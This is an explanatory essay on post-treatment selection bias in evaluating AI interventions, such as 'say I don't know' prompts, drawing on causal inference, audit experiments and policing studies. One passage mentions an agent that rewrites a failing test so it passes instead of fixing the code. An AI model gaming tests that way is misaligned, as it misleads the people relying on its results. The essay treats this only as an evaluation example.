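# Conditioning on downstream choices when evaluating AI interventions

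## Interventions, outcomes and the choices that come between them

To measure the effect of a change to an AI system, researchers usually run the system with and without the change and compare the results. The comparison can mislead when the change also affects a choice that the system or its user makes along the way, and the researchers keep only the cases where that choice went one way. For example, a developer might add a line to a language model's prompt telling it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, and find that its accuracy on the factual questions it answers rises sharply. The model may have become better at answering because the new line makes it check its first guess, but the same rise could occur if it were no better and simply skipped the hard questions, leaving an easier set to be scored.

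Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this sort in *I-CALM*. They argue that a lower rate of false answers among answered questions, the usual measure, is not enough to show that a model declines well, because a model can lower that rate simply by refusing more often. Working out why the rate fell requires a few terms from causal inference, most of them older than language models.

### Potential outcomes and the total effect

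An intervention is a change that an experimenter makes to an AI system, to its input or to people's access to it, to measure the change's effect. Examples are the added line, a round of further training, an edit to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a coding assistant that a company gives to half its programmers. Each condition in the comparison is called an arm. The outcome is whatever the experimenter measures at the end. In the running example, the outcome is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it answers incorrectly or declines. Other scorings are possible and measure somewhat different things, but any scoring has to cover every question, including the ones the model declined.

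Let T be 1 for the arm with the added line and 0 for the arm without it. Each question has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score it would get with the line, and Y(0) is the score it would get without it. A question about an obscure treaty might have Y(0) = 0, because the model guesses wrong, and Y(1) = 0, because the model declines, so the line makes no difference to its score. The total effect is the average difference over all cases, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], regardless of any choices made between the intervention and the outcome. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same notation to decisions throughout a model's development. There, Y(a) is the result a system would produce if its developer set some component to a. The component might be a prompt template, a mixture of training data or a rule for choosing which model receives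 each query.

The notation treats "the intervention" as one thing, which is doubtful for prompts. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that one change to a prompt can be worded in many ways, each strictly a different version of the treatment. An experimenter can change a patient's gender in a medical prompt by swapping the pronouns or by stating the gender outright, and the output may change because of the wording rather than the gender. Causal inference already has remedies. An experimenter can specify the wording until the remaining variation no longer matters, vary it and show that the effect is stable, or work out when an average over wordings is still meaningful. "Say you don't know if you are unsure" and "answer only if you are certain" could easily have different effects, so a study that tests only one of them doesn't measure the effect of the other.

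The notation also assumes that the result for one case does not depend on which arm the other cases are in. This holds for separate questions, each in a fresh context, but may not hold for programmers who sit next to each other and swap tips about the assistant.

In most sciences half of the potential outcomes are missing for good. A patient takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody sees the other result. Random assignment still makes it possible to estimate average effects. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, the assignment is independent of the potential outcomes, and the two groups will on average be alike in everything that was already true before the flip, including things nobody thought to measure. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, a guide for political scientists, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres identify this independence as the main assumption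 that lets the difference between two group averages estimate the average effect. Without it the comparison can be badly misleading. Frauen and colleagues describe a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. Someone who reads the logs naively may conclude that the larger model performs worse, when it was only given harder queries.

Random assignment makes it fair to compare everything assigned to one arm with everything assigned to the other, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison within a subset chosen afterwards.

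### Later choices

A later choice is an action that the model or a person takes after the intervention and before the experimenter measures the outcome, and that the intervention may change. Statisticians use the broader term "post-treatment variable". Four kinds of later choice are common in work on AI.

A model may answer a question or decline it, as in the opening case. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies this choice by giving models a set of multiple-choice questions, then giving them the same questions again with the option of not answering.

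A model may also follow a hint or ignore it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model exam questions with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The later choice is whether the model's final answer is (B). Some tests of written reasoning score only the cases where adding the hint changed the answer to the hinted one. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) distinguish this selection rule from the more common practice of keeping only correct answers.

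An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, may be asked to repair a program and instead rewrite the failing test so that it passes. If a developer adds a warning against such cheating and then compares code quality among honest runs only, the warning has probably changed which runs are honest, and therefore which runs are compared.

Finally, a person may finish a task or drop out. If programmers with an assistant give up less often than programmers without one, the finished tasks in the two arms come from different mixtures of people and problems. Montgomery and colleagues group dropout with deliberate exclusions, such as removing participants who fail an attention check, although the researcher doesn't plan dropout and it may not feel like a choice.

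Whether researchers can safely condition on a variable depends more on when it is measured than on what it measures. Montgomery and colleagues imagine a trial of a civics class whose outcome is whether the students later vote. A researcher who records the students' interest in politics before the class can safely compare the arms among the less interested students. If the researcher records it after the class, the same comparison is unsafe because the class may have raised the interest of some students and not others. The same applies to question difficulty when testing a new prompt. Researchers can compare the arms on hard questions if separate runs have established beforehand which questions are hard. They can't safely sort the questions by how confident the model sounds under the new prompt, because the prompt may have changed how confident it sounds.

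A workable test is whether the variable could have taken a different value had the case been in the other arm. If it could, then conditioning on it, either by restricting the analysis to cases with one value or by adjusting for it in a regression, gives up the protection of random assignment. A comparison of arms that uses only the cases where a particular later choice was made is a selected comparison.

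### The causal graph

Four variables are enough to show the source of the problem. T is the arm, S is the later choice (S = 1 when the model answers), and Y is the outcome. U is a trait of the case that affects what happens and that the researcher sees only partly or not at all. In the running example, U is how hard the question is for this model.

An arrow runs from T to S, because the added line makes the model decline more often. Another runs from U to S, because hard questions also make it decline. A third runs from U to Y, because the model gets fewer hard questions right. The core of the graph is therefore

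T → S ← U → Y

and two further arrows are possible. One goes straight from T to Y, if the added line makes the model check its work. The other goes from S to Y, since a declined question cannot score 1.

The graph has no arrow between T and U, and this is an important assumption. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions of such a graph lie in its missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown size, while a missing arrow means there is none. Here, either random assignment or the use of the same questions in both arms supports the assumption.

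The same graph fits the other later choices if its variables are relabelled. For the hint, U might be how strongly the model already leaned towards (B). For the agent, it might be how hard the honest repair is, and for the programmer, skill or patience. Pan and Pan use a larger, seven-variable graph for tests in which an experimenter edits a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In that graph too, task difficulty has arrows into both the outcome and the variable that determines which cases the analysis keeps.

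In the four-variable graph, S is a collider, a variable with two or more causes, so called because the arrowheads meet there. Conditioning on a collider can make its causes dependent even if they were independent before. Pearl illustrates this with two fair coins. Knowing how the first landed doesn't help you predict the second. But if a truthful witness reports that at least one landed tails, two heads is ruled out and three equally likely results remain. The second coin must then be tails if the first is heads, but is tails only half the time if the first is tails. Conditioning on the report has made the coins dependent, although neither influenced the other.

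Restricting the analysis to answered questions plays the same role as the witness. Among those questions, the presence of the cautious line in the prompt is evidence that the question was easy, because it passed a stricter filter. T and U are now correlated, and U affects Y, so the arms can differ in accuracy even if the line had no effect on the model's answers. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for medical researchers, likewise explains that when inclusion in a study depends on variables that both the exposure and the outcome affect, analysing only the included people means conditioning on a collider. The size of the error depends on quantities that are not in the causal diagram.

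In the graph, the total effect includes the direct arrow from T to Y. It also includes the route from T through S to Y, because declining is one of the added line's effects. It excludes the route that passes through S and back up to U, which stays closed as long as the analysis does not condition on S.

### Seeing a choice and setting it

The probability P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is how often a model is right on the questions it chose to answer. How often it would be right if something made it answer every question is a different quantity, which Pearl writes as P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)). He defines it by taking the causal model of how the data arise, replacing the rule that normally determines S with the constant S = 1, and leaving everything else unchanged. This removes the arrows into S from the graph, so difficulty no longer affects whether the model answers, though it still affects whether the answer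 is right.

If a model declines mostly hard questions, the first quantity will be higher than the second. The difference matters when comparing arms, because the first quantity describes different sets of questions for T = 1 and T = 0, while the second describes the same set for both.

Pearl shows that seeing a variable take a value and setting it to that value give the same result when the unobserved causes of the outcome are independent of that variable. For example, if a coin flip decided which questions a model answered, its accuracy on those questions would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on all of them, but real models do not decline questions at random.

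Many people use "controlling for" a variable and "holding constant" interchangeably, but Pearl classes the first as a statistical concept, which describes observed data, and the second as a causal one. The difference mattered in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, where Han (2026) tested whether training a model towards a terser style made it leave out risk warnings when it discussed securities, and whether the shorter responses explained the omissions. Han first adjusted for response length in a regression, but discarded that approach because the training had itself changed the length. The replacement was to tell every version of the model how long its response should be, with targets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters. Han then grouped the responses by the length requested rather than the length written, because a model that overshoots its target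 has again made a choice after the training.

Zong and colleagues set the choice in the opening case by adding a second step. The model first answers or declines, and whenever it declines, they require its best guess, so that every question has an answer to score. A small doubt remains about whether a guess given under pressure is the answer the model would have given if it had never been allowed to decline. This is again the problem of versions of a treatment, now applied to S.

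### What is different when the subject is a model

A language model can answer the same survey twice with no memory of the first time. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this to simulate each respondent with and without information about the economy, keeping demographic traits the same. The difference between the two answers is the information's effect on that respondent. The paper concludes that the analysis need not rely on the potential outcomes framework, because both outcomes are observed.

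That holds for a system that always gives the same output for the same input, but most language models draw their output at random. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) formalizes this by treating the observed output as a draw from a probability distribution, which is fixed by the model, the prompt, the inputs and decoding settings such as temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). A fully predictable model is a special case. A rollout is one sampled run from a given starting point. Macar and colleagues ran each of their questions 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, because a single rollout gives little evidence of how often a model would pick the hinted answer.

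For a sampled model, each question has a probability of a correct answer and a probability of a refusal in each arm. More rollouts give more precise estimates of these probabilities, as far as the budget allows, but no particular run with the added line is the counterpart of a particular run without it. This makes it difficult to use any method that groups cases by what the choice would have been in both arms.

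Running every question in both arms balances difficulty exactly, whereas random assignment would balance it only on average. The selection problem remains, because the balance holds for the full set of questions and which of them get answered still depends on the model. Han makes the same observation about a benchmark of social bias, where the set of items a model answers is itself an outcome of the training.

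The larger advantage is that an experimenter can intervene partway through a run. Macar and colleagues cut off a model's written reasoning after a chosen sentence, keep everything before it, and sample many continuations from there. They also take reasoning that a model wrote while it could see a hint, paste the opening part under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue. Either way, the experimenter fixes a step that the model would otherwise have produced itself. The experimenter can write the replacement text or sample from the model until it produces a sentence with the desired meaning. Macar and colleagues call an edit "on-policy" when the model could plausibly have written it at that point. Handwritten and sampled edits may look the same in terms of the do-operator, since both set S, but a sentence the model would never have written can be a poor guide to what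 happens when the model reaches that step unaided.

Researchers have less of this freedom with people, even when those people are using a model. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, observe that random sampling turns everyday use of a chatbot into a stream of "micro experiments", each with one participant, who got one reply and could have got another. An analyst who has saved the query can sample other replies the user might have seen, but can't observe how the user would have reacted to them. Because these potential outcomes are missing, as they are in medicine, researchers still need random assignment to estimate effects on the user. They can also seldom decide for someone whether to give up.

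## Why comparing only the cases that share a later choice misleads

### A thousand questions

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions both with and without the cautious line. The model answers the 400 easy questions either way and gets 90% of them right. Another 400 are hard, and the model answers them only without the line, getting 20% right. The remaining 200 are so obscure that it declines them either way. Suppose also that the line doesn't change whether any answer is correct, so if the model had to answer every question, it would get the same ones right with or without the line.

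| Questions | Number | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 360 right, 40 wrong | 360 right, 40 wrong |
| Hard | 400 | 80 right, 320 wrong | no answer |
| Obscure | 200 | no answer | no answer |
| Right, among answered questions | | 440 of 800 (55%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Right, among all questions | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 360 (36%) |

Accuracy among answered questions rises by 35 points, although the model has not become better at answering any question. By declining more questions, it gives up 80 right answers and avoids 320 wrong ones, and the 35 points measure neither change. The total effect, which counts a declined question as 0, is a fall of 8 points because of the lost right answers. A developer who worries most about false answers may still think the trade is good, and a score that penalizes wrong answers would reflect that.

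The 90% figure is accurate and useful for some purposes. If someone uses the model with the line in its prompt, nine in ten of its answers will be correct. But it is a mistake to subtract 55% from 90% and treat the difference as the line's effect on the quality of the model's answers.

### Splitting the selected comparison

Let S(1) be 1 if the model would answer a question with the line, and S(0) be 1 if it would answer without it. Since the same questions appear in both arms, the selected comparison is

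E[Y(1) | S(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1].

The two averages cover different questions, the easy ones on the left and the easy and hard ones on the right. To separate the consequences of that mismatch, subtract and then add back E[Y(0) | S(1) = 1], which is how the questions answered with the line would have scored without it. The comparison then splits into two terms:

- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = 1], the effect on the cases that make the choice under the intervention
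- E[Y(0) | S(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1], the difference in composition between the two groups of choosers

In the example, the model answers only the easy questions when the line is present. It scores 90% on those questions with or without the line, so the line's effect on them is 0. Without the line, the model also answers harder questions, and its score across all the questions it answers is 55%. The apparent 35-point improvement therefore comes entirely from a change in which questions the model answers.

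Another way to split the comparison starts from the 800 questions the model answers without the line. Adding the line lowers their average score from 55% to 45%, because the hard ones now score 0. That is an effect of −10 points, which leaves 45 points for composition. Both splits are correct, but they describe effects on different sets of questions, so anyone reporting "the effect among answered questions" needs to specify which arm's answered questions they mean.

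Nobody can observe E[Y(0) | S(1) = 1] in a trial on people. But the developer in the example can look it up in the other arm's results, at least if the model is predictable enough that "the questions it would answer" is a definite set.

Joffe, Small and Hsu (2007), in *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects*, give a medical example with the same structure. They imagine 1,000 patients with weak kidneys and a treatment for high blood pressure that has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. The treatment prevents kidney failure in 300 patients, whose risk of a heart attack is 20%. Another 200, whose risk is 30%, develop kidney failure with or without the treatment, and the remaining 500, whose risk is 10%, never develop it. Among patients with kidney failure, 30% of the treated and 24% of the untreated have heart attacks. The treatment looks harmful because it removes patients at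 lower risk from the group with kidney failure.

Those patients are now in the group without kidney failure, and they raise the rate among treated patients there to 13.75%, against 10% for the untreated. So the treatment looks harmful in both groups, even though the rate over all patients is 17% in each arm. Controlling for kidney failure in a regression doesn't help. Montgomery and colleagues show that controlling for a variable of this kind produces a weighted average of the errors within its groups. In the kidney example, weighting the two errors by group size gives an apparent harm of about 4.5 points.

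### Opening one path and blocking another

Conditioning on a later choice can go wrong in two ways, which have different remedies. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows each in its own small causal graph.

In the collider graph described earlier, T → S ← U → Y, conditioning on S opens the path through U even though S has no influence on Y. Montgomery and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined civics class, assuming that neither the class nor a student's interest in politics affects voting. The class raises interest mainly among students from better-off families, who are also more likely to vote. The students who remain uninterested after the class are therefore poorer on average than the uninterested students who never took it. They also vote less, so a comparison of only uninterested students makes the class appear to reduce turnout.

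The other graph is T → S → Y, where part of the intervention's effect runs through the choice. Holding the choice fixed removes that part. In a version of the running example that isolates this fault, the line makes the model decline, at random, half of the 800 questions it would otherwise answer. It answers 400 and gets 220 right. Accuracy among answered questions is 55% in both arms, so the selected comparison is zero, but the share of all questions the model gets right has halved from 44% to 22%.

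A researcher may want to block a path. A developer might reasonably ask whether the line would change the model's answers if declining were impossible, and in the altered example the right answer is zero. An open path through U is always a problem, because it distorts the estimates of both the direct and total effects. In the original example, the selected comparison both blocks the path through declining and opens the path through U. It gives +35 points, while the total effect is −8 and the effect with declining ruled out is 0.

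### What fixes the sign

Whether the bias makes a more cautious model look better or worse depends on which questions the model stops answering. The composition term is positive if the cases that make the choice under the intervention would have done better, even without it, than the cases that make the choice in the other arm. If the line had instead made the model decline medical questions, and those happened to be easy for it, accuracy among answered questions would have fallen.

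Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, work out the exact condition for variables with two values. Write p(t, u) for the probability that the model answers in arm t, where u is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one. Among answered questions, the association between the line and hardness has the same sign as

p(0, 0) × p(1, 1) − p(1, 0) × p(0, 1).

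Without the obscure questions, the example gives 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, which means answered questions are less likely to be hard when the line is present. Hardness lowers accuracy, so the bias in accuracy is positive.

The expression is zero when the line cuts the answer rate by the same proportion for easy and hard questions. Suppose the model answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones without the line, and 45% and 30% with it. Three-fifths of the answered questions are then easy in both arms. Accuracy among answered questions is 62% in both, provided that among easy questions, and among hard ones, whether the model answers does not depend on whether it would be right. There is no bias in this case, even though the line and the difficulty both affect whether the model answers. But equal proportional cuts would be a coincidence, and an instruction to decline when unsure is meant to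 produce unequal ones.

The size of the bias also depends on how strongly the trait affects the outcome. If the model got 85% of the hard questions right instead of 20%, dropping all of them would raise accuracy among answered questions by only 2.5 points.

The direction of the false association can be hard to guess without knowing the selection rates. Nguyen and colleagues adapt two hospital samples from a 1946 paper by Berkson. Both come from the same population of 10 million, in which 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. Both conditions make people more likely to enter the hospital sample. In the first sample, 4.9% of people with diabetes and 3.3% of people without it have an inflamed gallbladder. In the second, the figures are 5.4% and 5.7%. The false association is therefore positive in the first sample and negative in the second, although the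 samples differ only in people's probabilities of entering them.

### When conditioning is harmless

There are two main situations in which a comparison among choosers has a sound causal meaning, and they justify different conclusions.

In one, the intervention does not affect the choice. If S(1) = S(0) for every case, the same cases make the choice in both arms, the composition term is zero, and the selected comparison is the average effect on those cases, which may differ from the effect on the rest. Equal rates of the choice in both arms don't establish this condition. A new prompt could make a model decline 100 hard questions it used to answer and answer 100 easier ones it used to decline. The answer rate would stay the same, but the answered questions would be easier. Montgomery and colleagues warn against relying on a significance test here, because failing to detect an effect on the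 choice isn't evidence that the effect is exactly zero. The condition is safest to assume when the design guarantees it, for instance when the model commits to answering before it sees the new instruction.

In the other situation the intervention may affect the choice, but the choice and the outcome share no unmeasured cause. Write Y(t, s) for the outcome a case would have if the experimenter set the arm to t and the choice to s. The argument then goes as follows:

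1. Assignment to the arms is random, so the arms are alike in everything that came before.
2. No unmeasured trait affects both S and Y.
3. The cases in arm t that make the choice are therefore a fair sample of how all cases would do in that arm if they made it, so E[Y | T = t, S = 1] = E[Y(t, 1)].
4. Subtracting one arm from the other gives E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)].

The result is a controlled direct effect, the effect of the intervention when the choice is set to the same value in both arms. It excludes any effect the intervention has by changing the choice. The version of the example in which declining is random meets these premises. There, the selected comparison correctly estimates a controlled direct effect of zero, while the total effect is −22 points.

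If the shared causes are known and measured before the intervention, a researcher can compare outcomes within groups of similar cases. In the original example, comparing only the easy questions gives 90% against 90%, which is correct. The hard questions can't be compared, because the model never answers them when the line is present. This method requires the model to make the choice in some cases of each type in both arms, and a strong intervention may leave no such cases.

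"The effect at a given value of the choice" is ambiguous. Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, distinguishes two questions that look alike in symbols. The first is what outcomes we would see among people who reach a certain level of the later variable after everyone is given the treatment. The second is what outcomes the people now at that level would have had under the treatment. In his example, education raises skill, and skill alone determines salary. If we assign people different amounts of schooling and then compare those who reach the same skill level, schooling makes no difference to their pay. But many of the people now at that skill level had little schooling, and with more they would have become more skilled and earned more.

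Pearl remarks that researchers rarely want the first of these questions answered for its own sake. Joffe and colleagues are more open to it, and suggest that such figures may help with decisions. Tests of language models somewhat support their view, because a developer choosing between two prompts may well want to know how reliable the answers shown to users will be under each. The 90% and the 55% are correct answers to that question. But in Pearl's formulation, the treatment can change which cases are in the group, so the gap between the figures can't show that the prompt improved the answer to any particular question.

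Cinelli and colleagues add a simpler harmless case, in which the later variable depends on the intervention and has no other connection with the outcome. If a prompt makes a model end its replies with a polite sign-off, and the sign-off has nothing to do with correctness, then controlling for it introduces no bias, though it may make the estimate less precise. Conditioning on a consequence of the outcome, however, generally misstates the size of any effect. For example, if users tend to mark correct answers as helpful, restricting the analysis to answers marked helpful means selecting partly on correctness. Cinelli and colleagues note that if the intervention has no effect at all, this selection doesn't create a false one, provided nothing else links the intervention to the marks.

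### How often experimenters make the mistake

Statisticians have written about the problem for decades, and papers on it commonly cite Paul Rosenbaum's *The consequences of adjustment for a concomitant variable that has been affected by the treatment* (1984), where "concomitant variable" means one measured alongside the outcome. Researchers have been slow to change their practice. Montgomery and colleagues examined the 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 conditioned on a variable the treatment could have affected. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, eleven dropped cases because of one, and eight did both. Nine articles even showed that the treatment affected the variable. These counts don't establish how many conclusions are wrong, since some of the analyses were secondary and the resulting bias may sometimes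 be small.

Montgomery and colleagues ran their own experiment to find out how large this bias can be. In April 2017, they showed 1,234 online participants a short biography of Allison Eid, then a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A random part of the sample also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. Most of them leaned Democratic, and the endorsement lowered support by 0.214 points.

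The researchers then tested, as a reviewer might ask, whether the effect depended on how far a participant's own politics seemed to be from Eid's. Participants had placed her on a seven-point ideological scale after reading the biography. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257 among those who put her within one point of themselves and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest, and both results were highly significant. Controlling for ideological distance in a regression shrank the effect to 0.057, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

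These comparisons can't establish that the endorsement pleased one group and annoyed the other, though it may have. The endorsement made Eid look about one point more conservative, so it changed who felt close to her. Among participants who felt close, the treated group's average ideology was 4.6 on the seven-point scale, where 7 is conservative, compared with 3.7 for the controls. Participants had reported their ideology before reading anything, so the endorsement can't have caused this gap by changing their views. The analysis was therefore comparing people who had read about Trump with more liberal people who had not.

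Montgomery and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in which citizens paid into a common pot and an authority could penalise those who did not. The game varied how the authority was paid and how much the citizens could see, and measured whether they helped or hindered enforcement. The original analysis left out groups in which the authority had targeted someone who had paid while another citizen had not, a choice that the rules of the game could influence. With all the data included, citizens who could see everything still supported an authority less if its pay came from the penalties. But the apparent effect of hiding information from citizens whose authority drew a fixed salary reached conventional significance only with the exclusions and added controls for earlier behaviour in the game. The estimate moved from −0.575 to −0.719, a less striking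 change than the one in significance.

Audit experiments, in which researchers send matched requests under different names to measure discrimination, resemble tests of model refusals more closely. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) reanalyses one in which White, Nathan and Faller (2015) emailed US election officials to ask what the sender needed to do to vote. Officials replied to 70.5% of the emails with a non-Latino white name and 64.8% of those with a Latino name. White and colleagues also compared how friendly the replies were, but they could do this only for officials who had replied.

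Among replies alone, those to Latino names were friendly 3.5 percentage points less often, and the confidence interval included zero. When Coppock counted missing replies as not friendly, the gap grew to 6.1 points and was clearly distinguishable from zero. White and colleagues had also run this analysis and put it in a footnote. The second figure includes the gap in reply rates, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the bias from comparing only replies. A closer check uses the 719 matched pairs of officials in which both replied. The gap there was about 5.5 points, as one would expect if the officials who still answered a Latino name were somewhat friendlier to begin with. But this check assumes that every official in those pairs would also have replied to the other name, which nobody can verify. Without an assumption of that sort, the data are consistent with effects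 anywhere from −66 to +65 points. Coppock found the same kind of conditioning in 7 of 20 audit studies of legislators and 9 of 29 audit studies of employers.

### A hard case: records of police stops

In all these experiments the researchers knew how many cases had dropped out. Studies of police conduct often don't have that number, because they rely on records of the people officers stopped. A dispute over such studies is a good test of how far the warning against conditioning extends, because one side argues that conditioning can be harmless when the question is well defined.

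Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, analyse encounters, meaning every time police see a civilian. The intervention is the civilian's race. They imagine replacing the civilian with a comparable person of another race who behaves the same way. The later choice is whether the officer makes a stop, and the outcome is whether the officer uses force. Unrecorded suspicion or a sense of threat affects both. Suppose officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop others whatever they are doing. The white civilians they stop will then be more dangerous on average, officers will use force on more of them, and a comparison of stops may seem to show bias against white people.

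Using New York City records from 2003 to 2013, Knox and colleagues calculate that an analysis that ignores selection would attribute about 10,000 handcuffings of Black and Hispanic civilians to racial bias. Their corrected estimate is about 56,000. The correction also raises the share of uses of force against these civilians that they classify as discriminatory from 10% to 39%. It requires an outside estimate of the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. It also assumes that officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would not stop a minority civilian. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, report that a coding error had set the outside estimate to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some comparisons, and that fixing it changed the results only slightly.

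*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) estimates the total effect as a ratio. If officers never use force on someone they don't stop, the risk of force in an encounter is the rate of stops times the rate of force among stops. The running example has the same structure, since a declined question can never be right. The ratio of accuracies among answered questions is 90/55, or 1.64, and the ratio of answer rates is 40/80, or 0.5. Their product, 0.82, is the ratio of accuracies among all questions, 36% to 44%.

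The developer knows both answer rates, but Zhao and colleagues had no count of encounters. They used surveys of the population and of people's contact with the police to approximate the racial mix of the people officers see. Among recorded stops, the risk of force was 1.29 times as high for Black civilians as for white ones. After the correction, the ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on the survey. Zhao and colleagues call the surveys crude approximations, and Knox and colleagues doubt that population figures can stand in for encounters, since police often stop people who live elsewhere. The corrected ratios are therefore weak evidence of the size of the disparity, but they show how much the estimate depends on encounter data that the records lack.

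Zhao and colleagues also prove that the effect among stopped civilians can have the opposite sign to the total effect, even with no hidden trait and a perfect estimate. For instance, if most encounters involve white civilians, the records may include many people whom officers stopped only because they were white. Had these people been Black, officers would not have stopped them or used force on them. They can outweigh the others in the average among recorded stops, even if officers stop Black civilians more often and treat them worse across all encounters.

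The defence of conditioning comes from *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020). Its main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. The paper defines the intervention as the race the prosecutor perceives, which an experimenter could in principle change by editing the report after the arrest. The arrest happens after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. Under this definition, restricting the data to arrested people conditions on something that happened before the intervention, even if the arrests were discriminatory.

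Moving the intervention makes the question coherent, but researchers still have to answer it with data in which the reports were not randomised. To do so, Gaebler and colleagues rely on an assumption they call subset ignorability, which means that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives is independent of the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perception. This is plausible if researchers can see everything the prosecutor saw. In simulations, estimates that used all of that information recovered the true effect, however biased the arrests were. When the researchers left the officer's report out of the analysis, the estimates were too low, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect at most 30% of the time.

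Applied to 25,918 felony arrests in one large US county, the method estimated that the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people than for similar white people, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.2. This estimate covers only the charging decision in one office. By design, it excludes discrimination in who was arrested or in what the officer wrote down, so a Black defendant whom police would not have arrested if white still counts as a case the prosecutor treated fairly.

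Gaebler and colleagues argue that such limits are unavoidable, because every study starts partway through a chain of decisions. Even a study of all encounters is conditioned on earlier police decisions about which neighbourhoods to patrol. They concede that their approach is hard to apply to an officer's use of force, where one person decides both whether to stop someone and what to do next. The officer has already seen the civilian when deciding to make the stop, so it is hard to imagine changing the civilian's perceived race before the second decision.

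In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) answered with a formal analysis of subset ignorability, which they regard as the key assumption behind studies that use records of stops. Macartan Humphreys, in a note titled *bias both ways*, reports that they dismissed the condition as a "knife edge". He suggests thinking of it instead as a border between bias in one direction and bias in the other. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' result that zero bias lies on a curve between regions of positive and negative bias. Seeing the condition as a border also weakens any general claim that records of stops must understate discrimination, though Humphreys stresses that this does not make Knox and colleagues wrong.

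The two sides disagree less about charging decisions than about the use of force. Conditioning on a choice is legitimate when the intervention acts after it, but that later intervention must be real, not just the original one relabelled. For example, suppose an AI system has a router that sends each query to one of two models. A developer who changes only the larger model's prompt can safely compare the queries that model receives, because the router makes its decision separately and doesn't receive the new prompt.

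The cautious line is more like the officer's case, because it was already in the prompt when the model decided whether to answer. To study the line's effect on answers alone, the developer could first let the model decide which questions to answer without the line. The developer would then add the line to a random half of the questions the model chose to answer, with no further chance to decline. In the running example, both halves would score about 55%.

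## Declined, missing and unusable answers in model tests

A model run can end without a scorable answer. The model may decline, a safety filter may cut it off, or the reply may be empty or so garbled that the scoring program finds no answer in it. Analysts can then drop the case, calculate how much it could have changed the result, or give it a separate score. Published tests of language models use all three approaches, often with little comment, and the choice can determine which model or prompt looks better.

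### Accuracy among attempts

Dropping these answers is the simplest option, and it yields a figure that sounds reasonable, the share of right answers among the questions a model attempted. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI, grades questions a model does not attempt separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers and few wrong ones, but models fall short in very different ways. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and declines 52%, with the older o4-mini, which is right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declines 1%.

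Without the declined questions, the newer model is right on 22 out of every 48, or 46%, and the older one on 24 out of 99, or 24%. Accuracy among attempts nearly doubles, although the newer model gives slightly fewer right answers. OpenAI reports all three rates but doesn't make this comparison. It criticizes plain accuracy, which ranks o4-mini higher even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

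This comparison is between two different models, but the arithmetic is the same for one model with and without a new prompt or a round of training. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about entities in a knowledge graph, includes an even cleaner pair of models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both give acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama declines to answer far more of the remaining questions. The table shows both pairs beside the running example of the cautious line.

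| Test | Model or arm | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among attempts | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 99% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 33% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 40% | 96% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 56% | 49% |
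| Running example | Without the line | 44% | 36% | 20% | 55% | 64% |
| Running example | With the line | 36% | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% |

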